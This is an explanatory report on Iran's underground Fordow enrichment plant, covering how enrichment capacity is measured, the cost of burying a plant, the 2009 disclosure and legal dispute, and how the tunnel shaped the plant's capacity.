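# Fordow: Iran's underground enrichment plant, what burying it cost, and what that implies for buried AI computing sites

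## How enrichment capacity is counted, and what burying a plant can cost

The Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant enriches uranium inside a mountain about 30 kilometres north of the Iranian city of Qom. Iran adapted it from a tunnel site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guards Corps, a branch of its armed forces. The design had two halls of eight cascades each, about 3,000 centrifuges in all, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's site profile, *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant*. Iran kept the plant secret until September 2009, when it declared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects declared nuclear sites. Iran said it had put the plant underground to protect it from attack, but American analysts suspected it was a covert source of bomb material. Enrichment began in December 2011, stopped under Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers, and later resumed, reaching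 60% uranium-235, close to the level used in bombs. The United States bombed the plant in June 2025. Enrichment capacity has a standard unit, so the cost of building underground can be measured per unit of output.

### Isotopes, centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium is mostly two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which splits and releases energy in a reactor or a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not contribute directly. The two are chemically identical, so every commercial enrichment process has separated them by their difference in mass, which is a little over 1%.

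An enrichment plant works on uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at fairly low temperatures. A centrifuge, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp describe it in Physics Today (2008), is a hollow cylinder, called the rotor, that spins at very high speed. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall, and a circulating flow inside the rotor carries the lighter ones to the top and the heavier ones to the bottom. Scoops draw off the product, which is slightly richer in uranium-235 than the gas that went in, and the waste, or "tails", which is slightly poorer. Output rises with the rotor's length and steeply with its speed, so designers want light, strong materials. Iran's first-generation machine, the IR-1, has aluminium rotors, and the later IR-6 probably has carbon-fibre ones.

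A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Its separation factor, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the product divided by the same ratio in the tails, is typically 1.2 to 1.5. Engineers therefore pipe machines together into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow. Even with first-generation centrifuges, 30 to 40 stages in series are enough to produce bomb material. The IAEA (2009) found 164 IR-1s in each cascade at Iran's main plant. The IAEA (2011) later reported that Iran had enlarged 15 of those cascades to 174 machines, the size it also chose for Fordow.

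Four levels of enrichment recur in Fordow's history. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%. At 20%, uranium is legally classed as highly enriched rather than low-enriched, and some research reactors use fuel close to 20%. Iran began producing 60% material in 2021. Weapon-grade uranium is about 90% or more. These percentages are a poor guide to how much enrichment work remains, which is measured in a separate unit of effort.

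### The separative work unit

The physicist Paul Dirac worked out in 1941 how to rate a separating machine regardless of what gas happens to be in it. His idea was to assign each batch of uranium a "value" that depends on its mass and its concentration, and to credit the machine with the value it adds. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, a tutorial for the Federation of American Scientists, set out the result:

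SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of the product, waste and feed, in kilograms of uranium. The terms xp, xw and xf are the fractions of uranium-235 in each; for natural uranium feed, xf = 0.00711. V is Dirac's value function, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either direction. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in, measured in separative work units (SWU). It measures effort, not energy. A plant's capacity is given in SWU per year.

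Two conservation rules determine the masses of feed, product and tails. All the uranium that enters must leave (F = P + W), and so must all the uranium-235 (F·xf = P·xp + W·xw). The operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails, and this changes the SWU required, so a SWU figure is incomplete without the tails concentration. A kilogram of 5% uranium takes 7.9 SWU with tails at 0.25%, based on figures in the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry reference page. With tails at 0.20%, it takes 8.9 SWU but about a kilogram less natural uranium.

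The usual target for a bomb is the IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 27.8 kg of metal at 90% enrichment. The IAEA safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It includes an allowance for processing losses and is not a critical mass. Barzashka and Oelrich put the work needed to produce it from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3%, at 5,360 SWU. The process uses about 6,060 kg of feed and leaves about 6,030 kg of waste. The product term in the formula contributes only about 49 SWU, and nearly all the rest comes from stripping the six tonnes of natural uranium down to 0.3%.

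Most of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches a few percent, because the early stages handle the most material. Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the early stages have to process all the other atoms along with it. By 5%, more than nine tenths of the material has been removed as tails, so the later stages process far less. The table applies the formula to one significant quantity, enriched in steps. The calculation assumes that tails from the later steps come out at the natural level and rejoin the feed.

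| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 5% | 580 kg | 4,160 SWU | 78% |
| 20% | 129 kg | 4,930 SWU | 92% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,250 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 27.8 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

The exact shares move with the tails, but the shape does not.

A single centrifuge does very little of this work. In *Beyond the IR-1*, a survey of Iran's centrifuges, Voûte and Lincy (2021) put the IR-1's output at about 0.8 SWU per year when it runs in a cascade, so producing one significant quantity in a year would take about 6,700 of them. Iran claims 10 SWU per year for the IR-6, which would reduce the number to about 540. The IR-6's actual output is probably lower, since Iran also claims 6 SWU per year for its second-generation IR-2m, which some outside experts estimate at 3 or 4 in operation.

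Power reactors need far more separative work than bombs do. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that a plant able to fuel one large reactor needs about 109,000 SWU per year, and that the same plant could instead make 20 significant quantities a year from natural uranium. If the operator started with reactor fuel at 3.3% and accepted wasteful tails of 1.2%, the plant could make 85 a year. A plant much too small to be useful for electricity can still be very useful for weapons, especially if a larger plant elsewhere has already done the first 78% of the work. Cost per SWU measures what a builder paid for capacity, but the value of that capacity to the builder depends on where in the enrichment chain it sits.

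### Natanz and the duty to declare

Iran's larger enrichment plant, the Fuel Enrichment Plant, was in underground halls at Natanz, in Isfahan province. Natanz also had a small Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant for testing machines and for limited production. Iran's design for one of the main plant's two halls called for 144 cascades, compared with 16 at Fordow.

A state that has accepted full IAEA safeguards must tell the agency about new nuclear plants, and the central legal dispute over Fordow was about when Iran had to do so. A provision called Code 3.1 sets the deadline. The original 1976 version required notice no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009). That left inspectors too little time to prepare, so in the early 1990s the agency modified the code to require notice as soon as a state decides to build a plant. Iran accepted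 the modified code in February 2003, shortly after outsiders had exposed Natanz.

Iran later said that it had stopped applying the modified code in March 2007, in protest at UN sanctions, and that the 180-day rule governed Fordow. The agency never accepted that a state could withdraw from the code on its own. In his 2009 *Introductory Statement* to the IAEA Board, Director General Mohamed Elbaradei called the late notice inconsistent with Iran's obligation. In June 2024 the board was still calling on Iran to implement the modified code, "which is a legal obligation for Iran", and the IAEA (2025) repeated the demand in a later report.

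The choice of rule determines when building a plant in secret becomes a violation. Under the old rule, a state could excavate and equip an entire plant without breaking any promise, provided it gave notice six months before introducing the first gas. Under the new one, a state that keeps its plans secret is in breach from the day it decides to build, and discovery at any stage has diplomatic consequences. Giving notice does not guarantee inspection. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in June 2025 and had still not let inspectors in by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

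### Hardening, concealment and small size

When people talk about "burying" capacity, they usually mean making a site hard to destroy, keeping it secret, and keeping it small. Fordow was all three for a while. A site can have any of these properties without the others, and each raises the cost of capacity in a different way.

Hardening means building a site to survive attack, whether or not the attacker knows where it is. Elbaradei reported that Iran's own phrase for it was "passive defence systems". The main plant at Natanz was hardened, under concrete and earth, long after its location had become public. The costs of hardening include excavation, lining, doors, ventilation and access tunnels. They depend mainly on how much space the builder protects, and very little on what it contains.

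Concealment means keeping a site's existence or purpose unknown, which doesn't require a tunnel. Wood, Glaser and Kemp point out that a centrifuge plant can sit in a building that looks like any other industrial one. It draws about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to a food-service business, while the older gaseous-diffusion plants drew 10,000. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so little gas leaks out, and the leaks are undetectable beyond a few kilometres. They estimate that a covert plant for enriching low-enriched uranium to weapon-grade could fit in 500 square metres, and that about 2,000 early centrifuges would produce some 90 kg a year. Such a plant would be cheap to build, but a single bomb would destroy it.

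Concealment slows a project and limits its size, because the builder has to buy parts discreetly, keep the workforce small, and find uranium feed that inspectors are not counting. Digging can make the site harder to hide, because tunnelling leaves roads, portals and heaps of rock that are visible in satellite images. Analysts later used such images to work out when construction at Fordow had begun.

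Small size is the easiest of the three to overlook, but it can occur without the other two. The pilot plant at Natanz was small, above ground and declared. A small plant still needs feed and withdrawal equipment, a power supply, a control room and guards, and it spreads their cost over fewer SWU. This affects centrifuge plants less than most factories, because an operator can add cascades one at a time. The World Nuclear Association calls the process economic even below 2 million SWU per year, but that threshold is small only by commercial standards and is far above the scale of Fordow or Natanz.

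In practice the three tend to occur together, since rock limits the size of a hall and a small hall is easier to hide. Better machines weaken this link because, as Voûte and Lincy note, more powerful centrifuges let a secret site be smaller for the same output. They can also raise the capacity of an existing tunnel. On Iran's claimed figure, replacing each IR-1 with an IR-6 would multiply a hall's capacity by about twelve, with no further digging.

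### The cost penalty

The cost penalty is the cost of a unit of capacity at the buried or hidden site, divided by the cost of the same unit at an ordinary one:

cost penalty = (cost of buried site ÷ its capacity) ÷ (cost of ordinary site ÷ its capacity)

A ratio of 1 means that burial added no cost, and a ratio of 2 means that each dollar bought half as much capacity as it would have without burial. For enrichment, the unit of capacity is SWU per year. The same ratio works for anything that can be counted, including AI chips.

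Civil works are the first part of the penalty. Suppose they make up a share s of the cost of an ordinary plant, and that going underground multiplies their cost by k while everything else costs the same. The penalty is then 1 + s(k − 1). If civil works are 30% of the cost and burial triples their cost, the penalty is 1.6. If they are 5%, the same tripling gives 1.1. So the penalty depends at least as much on the cost of the contents relative to the shell as on the price of tunnelling.

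The second part is equipment. Machines may cost more because the buyer has to evade sanctions or avoid attention, and an underground hall needs extra ventilation, cooling and backup power. The third part is delay, since capacity that arrives late is worth less. A crude way to count delay is to multiply the penalty by (1 + r) for each year lost, where r is the builder's annual discount rate. At 8%, a two-year delay adds about 17% to the penalty.

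The last part is forgone capacity, which takes two forms. First, a hall may stay partly empty, which spreads the cost of the excavation over fewer machines. In the example with a penalty of 1.6, leaving a fifth of the places empty raises the penalty to about 1.8, and adding a two-year delay raises it to about 2.1. These inputs are invented to show how the parts combine. Second, the site may be too small for all the capacity the builder wanted, which the ratio does not measure. A state that wanted 100 units and found room for 10 might have a modest penalty on each and still be 90 short, so the shortfall needs to be reported next to the ratio.

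The choice of "ordinary site" matters as much as any of these. Commercial plants are poor benchmarks, partly because the available figures are estimates for plans, not final bills. The French company Areva planned a plant in Idaho at $2 billion for 3.3 million SWU per year, or roughly $600 per SWU of annual capacity, but it was cancelled. The American Centrifuge Plant in Ohio was estimated at $3.5 billion for 3.8 million, or roughly $920, but work on it largely halted in 2009. The larger problem is that European centrifuges produce 40 to 100 SWU per year, against 0.8 for an IR-1, so a comparison with Fordow would attribute to the mountain costs that come from Iran's weaker centrifuges. Natanz is a much better match because it has the same IR-1s and the same builder. But its main plant is also underground, at a shallower depth, so comparing Fordow with it captures only the extra cost of the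 mountain and will tend to understate the penalty relative to a plain building on the surface.

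## 2001 to 2009: built in secret, found and disclosed

Delay is part of the penalty for burying a plant, and measuring it at Fordow requires a start date. Iran says work started in the second half of 2007, which would make Fordow a spare for Natanz that stayed secret for about two years. Documents that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018 give September 2001 as the planned start. If they are genuine, the plant began as part of a weapons programme and stayed secret for about seven years.

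### The Al Ghadir project

Israel holds the archive, which contains more than 55,000 documents according to the CNN article *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs* (Cotovio and Lendon). The fullest public analysis of the papers on Fordow is *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019). David Albright heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, and Frank Pabian is a satellite-imagery specialist retired from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The three had copies of some documents. For the rest they relied on Israeli officials, who briefed Albright on details such as the age of the undated papers.

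Iran rejects this account and says it designed the plant to make only low-enriched uranium. Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, called Israel's claims about the archive "childish" and "laughable" in 2018. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said he believed the documents were authentic. Albright told CNN that nobody could make up so much material, which is a fair argument for the archive as a whole but weak evidence that any single page is authentic.

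The site itself provides a better test. Albright and Pabian (2018), in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, laid a tunnel drawing from the archive over a satellite image of Fordow and found that the entrances lined up. A forger could have traced the entrances from a similar image, but a photograph of the plant's support buildings under construction, also from the archive, would have been much harder to fake. Albright and colleagues matched the photograph to satellite images and dated it to 2004 or earlier, at least three years before Iran says the enrichment project began.

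The photograph carries the name Al Ghadir and a project number from the Amad Plan, Iran's programme to build five nuclear weapons. Iran had organised Amad in the late 1990s out of earlier military research. An archive table from the first half of 2002 sets out the centrifuge part of the plan, with the progress made so far:

| Part of the project | Planned start | Planned finish | Progress expected by early 2002 | Actual progress |
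|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial model | 3 October 1999 | 18 March 2002 | 91% | 70% |
| Pilot plant | 21 March 2001 | 18 March 2002 | 38% | 4% |
| Production plant | 23 September 2001 | 18 March 2004 | 10% | 0% |

Albright and colleagues identify the production plant as Al Ghadir, and so as Fordow. The location of the pilot plant is still unknown. The project was already behind schedule when somebody drew up the table, so September 2001 is a date for the plan more than for the digging.

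Another document, a draft agreement between the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the civilian agency that ran Natanz, and the Ministry of Defence, shows what the plant was for. Israeli officials think it dates from 2001. The AEOI would hand the ministry the task of enriching uranium from 3% to over 90%, along with the drawings, methods and budget. The AEOI would remain responsible for enriching it to 3% and would supply that material to the ministry. Since most of the separative work comes at the start, the military plant could be much smaller than one that began with natural uranium. Albright and colleagues estimate that the arrangement roughly tripled the weapon-grade output Iran could expect from the site, to enough for one or two bombs a year. The draft doesn't specify where the 3% uranium would come from, but Natanz, which was also still secret, is the obvious candidate.

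The plan ended in 2003, when Iran broke up and reorganised Amad. By then inspectors were examining Natanz closely and the United States had invaded neighbouring Iraq. At some point afterwards the military passed the Fordow site to the AEOI. The archive contains nothing about this handover, so Albright and colleagues infer how it went from the similar transfer of a uranium mine and mill at Gchine. The archive does record the decision to transfer Gchine, and the Institute for Science and International Security dates the start of that transfer to 18 March 2003.

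American intelligence supports the outcome, though not the date. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, from September 2009, attributed the plant's development to the AEOI, citing multiple sources, even though the plant stood on a military base. A companion paper, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, added that only the most senior AEOI officials knew about it.

### Iran's dates and the satellite images

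Iran gave its own chronology in a letter of 28 October 2009, which the IAEA quoted at length in its 16 November report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009). Iran wrote that, as threats of military attack grew, it had prepared "contingency centers for various organizations and activities". Natanz was among the threatened targets, so the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) asked the Passive Defence Organization, which was in charge of these centres, for one where enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. According to the letter, the AEOI received Fordow in the second half of 2007, began building the plant then, and expected to operate it in 2011.

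The IAEA had bought commercial satellite images that did not fit this account well. They showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onwards. Several member states had also told the agency that design work on the plant started in 2006.

Brannan (2009) reviewed the public satellite images in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*. Those from June 2004, March 2005, January 2006 and June 2006 show little change, with the same two covered tunnel entrances in all four and a heap of excavated earth in at least the earlier ones. An image from mid-June 2007 shows construction materials near the entrances and what may be a cement store. Work must have resumed between 10 June 2006 and that image, and Brannan judged from the amount of material that it had begun at least several weeks before the image was taken. On this evidence, Iran's date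 of the "second half of 2007" is too late, though possibly by only a couple of months.

The images don't show what the older tunnels were for. Brannan thought in 2009 that they might have been unrelated to enrichment, since Iran has many tunnels on military bases and the AEOI could have picked one. Iran says much the same. Joshua Pollack, an arms control analyst, wrote on Arms Control Wonk (2010) that by this logic the AEOI would count a site as "general-purpose" for as long as it liked, and as a nuclear site only once somebody had "allocated" it.

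The archive drawings are evidence against this, because they show a centrifuge hall behind those entrances and, according to Israeli officials, date from before about 2004. If that is right, Iran's explanation for the site also fails. Ford (2009), in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, noticed this problem long before the archive was found. Outsiders exposed Natanz in August 2002. If Iran was already building a nuclear plant at Fordow by then, it couldn't have been responding to threats against Natanz, which it believed was still secret.

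Part of Iran's account may still be true. Nothing in the archive rules out a handover to the AEOI in 2007, and Iran had reason to fear an attack that year. The Amad planners also wanted a deeper site than Natanz, so both accounts include protection from bombing as a design aim and differ only on what Iran meant to protect.

### How intelligence agencies found the plant

Western agencies spent several years searching for a second, secret enrichment plant in Iran. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official called such a plant the "obvious option" for Iran, because inspectors at Natanz would notice if Iran began making bomb material there, and if Iran threw them out, everyone would conclude that it was doing so.

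American officials said they had first detected the site in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. agency suspects Iran is lying*. Identifying its purpose was harder than finding it, because satellite images could not show what was going into the tunnels, and an enrichment hall at an early stage looks like any other underground excavation. Albright and colleagues report that Britain, France, Israel and the United States had known of the site for years and classed it as an "enigma", a place whose purpose they couldn't agree on.

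This account comes from officials who spoke to Albright in 2009 and 2010. In late 2007, one of the four countries saw work in satellite images that made a nuclear use seem more likely. Another followed up and learned more, probably from human sources. By early 2009, all four had high confidence that Iran was building a centrifuge plant. Information about equipment being installed inside the mountain, such as cascade piping and measuring instruments, persuaded them.

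American officials gave inconsistent accounts of what they had known. At the White House briefing, one said that "from the very beginning" the United States had information that Iran intended a covert centrifuge plant. The Q&A issued the same day dated high confidence only to "earlier this year". Both may be literally true if early hints took two or three years to firm up. The official also said that disclosing the site early would have been "a terrible mistake", because Iran could then have claimed some other use for it. So the agencies waited while Iran built enough of the site to show the purpose they suspected.

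A reporter at the briefing pointed out that nuclear plants are harder to get rid of once they exist, and that the allies now had to deal with a nearly finished one.

The human source may have been Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defence minister whom Iran executed for espionage in January 2023. The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that a senior British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv in April 2008 to tell the Israelis that Britain had a well-placed spy in Iran. Three Western officials said Britain passed on Akbari's information about Fordow. Until then, by this account, Western agencies had thought the tunnels were for military storage. Two Iranians with links to the Revolutionary Guards said that in 2019, with Russian help, Iran identified Akbari as the source of the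 leak.

Iran's evidence for this is weak. State television showed videos of Akbari confessing, but in a recording his family obtained, he said his interrogators had coerced him. His family denies he was a spy but accepts many of the dates in the videos. Britain does not comment on intelligence matters. The Western officials' accounts are more persuasive, but the officials are anonymous.

A British source reporting by April 2008 fits the sequence in Albright and colleagues' study, in which one ally saw something on satellite images in late 2007 and another followed it up with human intelligence. The study was published in March 2019, four years before the press named Akbari. Akbari also had the right connections, as he was close to Ali Shamkhani. According to Albright, Pabian and Stricker's *Summary of Report*, Shamkhani headed the Defence Ministry when it drafted the agreement to take over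 weapon-grade enrichment. Somebody inside Iran very likely gave Fordow away, and it was probably Akbari.

As far as Albright and colleagues could determine, even with a source that good, no Western agency knew of the Al Ghadir project, or of its place in the Amad Plan, before Israel seized the archive, more than eight years after Fordow was disclosed. The 2009 American Q&A still held to the judgement that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and its drafters saw no contradiction between that and a secret plant at Qom. They knew that Fordow was about the right size to make one bomb's worth of material a year, but not that Iran had designed it to do so.

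### September and October 2009

Over the summer the American, British and French services began preparing a joint briefing for the IAEA, and American leaders wanted it ready by the third week of September. Before the briefing took place, Iran wrote to the IAEA on Monday 21 September that it had decided to build "a new pilot fuel enrichment plant" to enrich uranium to up to 5%, and that construction was under way. Iran gave almost no details and wrote that these would follow "in an appropriate and due time", according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*.

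The allies then hurried to share what they knew. On Wednesday 23 September, President Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, at the United Nations in New York, and on Thursday the three services briefed the IAEA in Vienna. On Friday morning the American, French and British leaders announced the plant together at a summit in Pittsburgh. Obama (2009), in *Remarks With President Nicolas Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Gordon Brown*, called its "size and configuration" inconsistent with a peaceful programme. Sarkozy threatened sanctions if Iran hadn't changed course by December. In an interview with Time magazine as they spoke, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said "We have no secrecy", according to ABC News' *Obama, Sarkozy and Brown Unite Against Iran*.

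The IAEA asked for access the same day. Iran agreed on 4 October, when Elbaradei visited Tehran, and sent preliminary design information on 18 October. Inspectors went in on 26 and 27 October, about a month after the announcement.

The inspectors found a plant at an advanced stage of construction with no centrifuges in it. The mounting pads were in place, along with many of the pipes, electrical cabinets and gas-handling traps, but nobody had connected them yet. Transformers and water chillers stood in a separate building. Iran said that some of the equipment had come from Natanz and that it had brought no nuclear material to the site. The inspectors looked at every area, took photographs and environmental samples, and concluded that the plant matched the design information.

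That match is less reassuring because Iran supplied the design information nearly four weeks after its letter, which gave it time to alter the drawings or the plant.

### The stripped hall

The IAEA's November report does not mention the work in one hall that some inspectors found most suspicious. According to Albright and colleagues, one of the two halls had piping that suited the low-enriched uranium Iran had declared. In the other, workers were tearing out the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the feed area, where ovens called autoclaves heat uranium hexafluoride into a gas before it enters the cascades. Iran said it was correcting mistakes, because it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger autoclaves. By the next visit, all the piping in that hall was gone.

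The inspectors knew that Iran had already installed some 8,300 centrifuges at Natanz, and they found it hard to believe that such an experienced builder had made these mistakes. Several concluded instead that Iran had designed the plant for the last steps towards weapon-grade uranium and was now converting it to make reactor-grade uranium. Enough highly enriched uranium in one container can start a chain reaction, so operators keep it in small vessels. Natural uranium carries no such risk, and a plant that starts from it uses large feed tanks. Converting the hall would therefore require digging out more space for the feed area, which Iran was doing. The inspectors also thought that the remaining equipment suited a low flow of highly enriched gas. Some came to believe that Iran had meant the first hall to enrich uranium from about 3–5% to 20%, and the second to take it to 60% and then 90%.

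ElBaradei took a much milder view in public. He told the New York Times that the plant was "nothing to be worried about", a bunker in case somebody bombed Natanz.

The suspicious reading has some problems. Albright and colleagues made it public years later and may not remember the sequence exactly. They put the second visit two weeks after the first, but the IAEA had scheduled it for the end of November. A member state has since obtained what it says is a cascade drawing from 2007, which shows a plan to make low-enriched uranium at Fordow. Albright and colleagues reply that the drawing could be a cover story prepared in case of discovery, or one of two designs Iran had ready. Either is possible, but an argument that fits contrary documents so easily deserves some caution. Iran would also have needed low-enriched uranium as feed. Inspectors were watching all of it at Natanz by then, so Iran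 would have had to divert it openly or find a secret supply.

The inspectors' inference still seems the better one for the plant's original design, mainly because the archive later pointed independently to the same purpose. The evidence is weaker for the plan as it stood in 2009. Iran did not help its case by giving the IAEA four different statements of the plant's purpose by early 2012.

### The dispute over Code 3.1

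Ahmadinejad defended Iran by saying that the rules required six months' notice before gas entered a plant and that Iran had given 18 months. The Carnegie Endowment quoted him and replied that he was wrong because the modified code had replaced that rule. Whether Iran had broken its obligations depended on whether it could lawfully return to the old rule in March 2007 and on when it decided to put centrifuges in the tunnel.

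Iran notified the IAEA on 29 March 2007 that it had "suspended" modified Code 3.1, saying its parliament had never ratified it. The agency asked Iran the next day to reconsider. Pollack's *Qom, In The Basement* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) reproduces the agency's full answer from that May. Code 3.1 is part of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules attached to Iran's safeguards agreement. Under Article 39 of that agreement, neither side can change those rules alone, and the agreement has no procedure for suspending them.

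Those who shared the agency's view held that ratification did not matter. On Arms Control Wonk, Andreas Persbo (2009), a verification specialist, compared the code to a mobile phone contract, arguing that the two sides had brought it into force by exchanging letters and that both would have to agree to end it. Acton (2009) reached the same conclusion in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* on the day of the Pittsburgh announcement.

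Not every lawyer agreed. Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argued in *The Qom Enrichment Facility* (2010) that the timing of the disclosure did not clearly violate any legal obligation. He saw the dispute as an example of a tension throughout the treaty system between stopping the spread of weapons and protecting the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

U.S. officials tried to avoid the argument about suspension by saying that construction had begun before March 2007, while Iran still accepted the modified code. That would put Iran in breach whether or not its later suspension of the code was valid. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Waiting for Answers on Fordo*, foresaw that Iran could say it had just been digging a hole in a mountain and had decided only later what to put there. If a state can dig a tunnel first and say later what it is for, the duty to declare a decision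 to build has very little force.

The IAEA instead avoided the question of dates. It argued that even if Iran had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, as Iran claimed, its silence until September 2009 was "inconsistent with its obligations". This argument works only if the modified code still bound Iran after March 2007. Ford called the wording an international bureaucrat's way of saying that Iran had violated its safeguards again. He pointed out that under the IAEA's statute the board "shall" report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and he predicted that nobody would even suggest doing so.

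The archive would considerably strengthen the American version. The modified code also requires a state to supply design information as a project moves through design and construction. If Iran planned the plant in 2001 and was building it when it accepted the code in February 2003, that duty would seem to have applied from the day it accepted. Iran would then have been in breach for four years before it tried to suspend the code.

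Building Fordow also defied the Security Council, which had ordered Iran since 2006 to stop all enrichment-related work. Iran did not recognise those resolutions, which it regarded as contrary to its right to peaceful nuclear technology.

### Porter's case against the American account

The investigative journalist Gareth Porter made the most detailed attack on the American chronology. Porter (2009) started from the National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, in which the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iran's covert enrichment work "probably had not been restarted through at least mid-2007". He asked how officials could now say they knew construction had begun before March 2007. He added that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the AEOI, had described taking over an ammunition dump in 2008 and only then starting on the plant.

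Porter also argued that Iran suspended the modified code to hedge against an air attack. In early 2007 the Bush administration was sending aircraft carriers to the Persian Gulf, and newspapers were reporting that it might attack. The US Navy began a large exercise there on 27 March, and Iran suspended the code two days later. An Iranian politician, Hamidreza Taraghi, explained shortly afterwards that Iran shouldn't volunteer information about its nuclear sites, because the Americans might misuse it. Porter thought Iran declared the plant in 2009 because it felt less threatened.

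He had found a real weakness in the American account. The official who said "we know" construction came first would not say when it had started, and the 2007 estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States understood the site "from the very beginning". But the estimate shows only what American analysts believed, and Iran may have been hiding the work from them successfully. Britain's information reached its allies only in April 2008. The satellite images are better evidence of the construction itself, and they show that work restarted at some point in the year before mid-June 2007. That period includes March 2007, so neither side could prove its case from public images in 2009. Salehi's date of 2008 is later than the dates indicated by the images and by Iran's own letter to the IAEA.

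Porter was also right that the reason for Iran's letter was less certain than newspapers suggested. In *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (Global Issues, 2009), he showed that reporters had relied entirely on unnamed officials for the story that Iran confessed because it was caught. The government's own accounts varied in confidence. At the briefing, officials believed that Iran had learned its secret was out. The public talking points stated only that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the letter, and the Q&A's answer to why Iran had come forward was "We do not know."

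Still, the timing favours the official story. Iran had stayed silent for years, then wrote in the same week for which the allies had prepared their briefing. A leak would explain that much better than a gradual easing of tension.

### How long the secret lasted

The answer depends on the start date, so the table measures each step from both the first construction visible on satellite images and the later restart, which is the closest available start date for the AEOI's plant.

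| Step | Date | Time since first visible work (2002) | Time since work resumed (June 2006 to June 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images suggest a nuclear use | Late 2007 | 5 to 6 years | ½ to 1½ years |
| Britain shares its information | April 2008 | 5 to 6 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Allies reach high confidence | Early 2009 | 6 to 7 years | 1½ to 2½ years |
| Public exposure | 25 September 2009 | About 7 years | 2¼ to 3¼ years |
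| First enrichment | December 2011 | 9 to 10 years | 4½ to 5½ years |

Iran kept the plant secret for seven years, but work was idle for much of that time. The images show little progress between mid-2004 and mid-2006. After work resumed in earnest, Iran had at most about two years before Britain told its allies what the plant was.

Secrecy let Iran finish the tunnel and build most of the plant before any government could object in public, but Iran enriched no uranium there in that time. American analysts had expected Fordow to start no earlier than 2010, and Iran's own target was 2011. When the three leaders spoke in Pittsburgh, the halls held no centrifuges. Iran fed in the first gas more than two years later, when IAEA inspectors were already visiting the site.

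## 2001 to 2025: Fordow's capacity compared with Natanz

### How the tunnel set the size of the plant

The shape of the tunnel limited the number of centrifuges at Fordow long before Iran brought any in. A drawing in the seized archive, which Albright and colleagues reproduced in 2019, shows the main hall as a straight gallery 250 metres long and 13 metres wide. The planners tried several layouts for it. Option A fits the cascades into a rectangle of 228 by 10 metres, and option B is the same but 2 metres wider.

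Option A has 18 cascades, each 21 metres long and 2 metres wide, with four centrifuges across. If the machines are evenly spaced, each takes up half a metre in both directions, which gives 42 rows of four, or 168 machines per cascade and 3,024 in all. The main hall is too narrow for the cascades to lie across it, and only ten fit end to end, so the planners put some side by side. They placed 16 in the main hall and the other two in a side tunnel at right angles to it.

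The grouping of the cascades may indicate what the planners wanted to make. Option A has two groups of six cascades, one of four and one of two. Albright and colleagues suggest that the groups of six would have enriched uranium from about 3% to 20%, the group of four to 60%, and the pair in the side tunnel to 90%. They call this consistent with, but not identical to, the method of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist whose smuggling network supplied Iran's first centrifuge designs. Khan enriched uranium in separate steps, with fewer machines at each successive step. The drawing is an early study, not a final design. The plant that Iran declared in 2009 had the 16 cascades of the main hall but not the pair in the side tunnel, which fits the theory, though an ordinary change of plan would also explain it.

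Published totals for those 16 cascades differ slightly. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) gives approximately 3,000 machines. Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, gives a design maximum of 2,976, or 186 per cascade. The cascades Iran later installed had 174 machines each, which would make a total of 2,784 for 16 cascades. Either total rounds to about 3,000. The difference is less than a tenth and matters far less than how well the machines worked.

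### Natanz in 2009

Natanz was much larger than Fordow, both as built and as planned. On 2 November 2009, a week after inspectors first saw Fordow's empty halls, Iran was feeding gas to 3,936 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant and had installed another 4,756. The total of 8,692 was about three times the number Fordow had room for.

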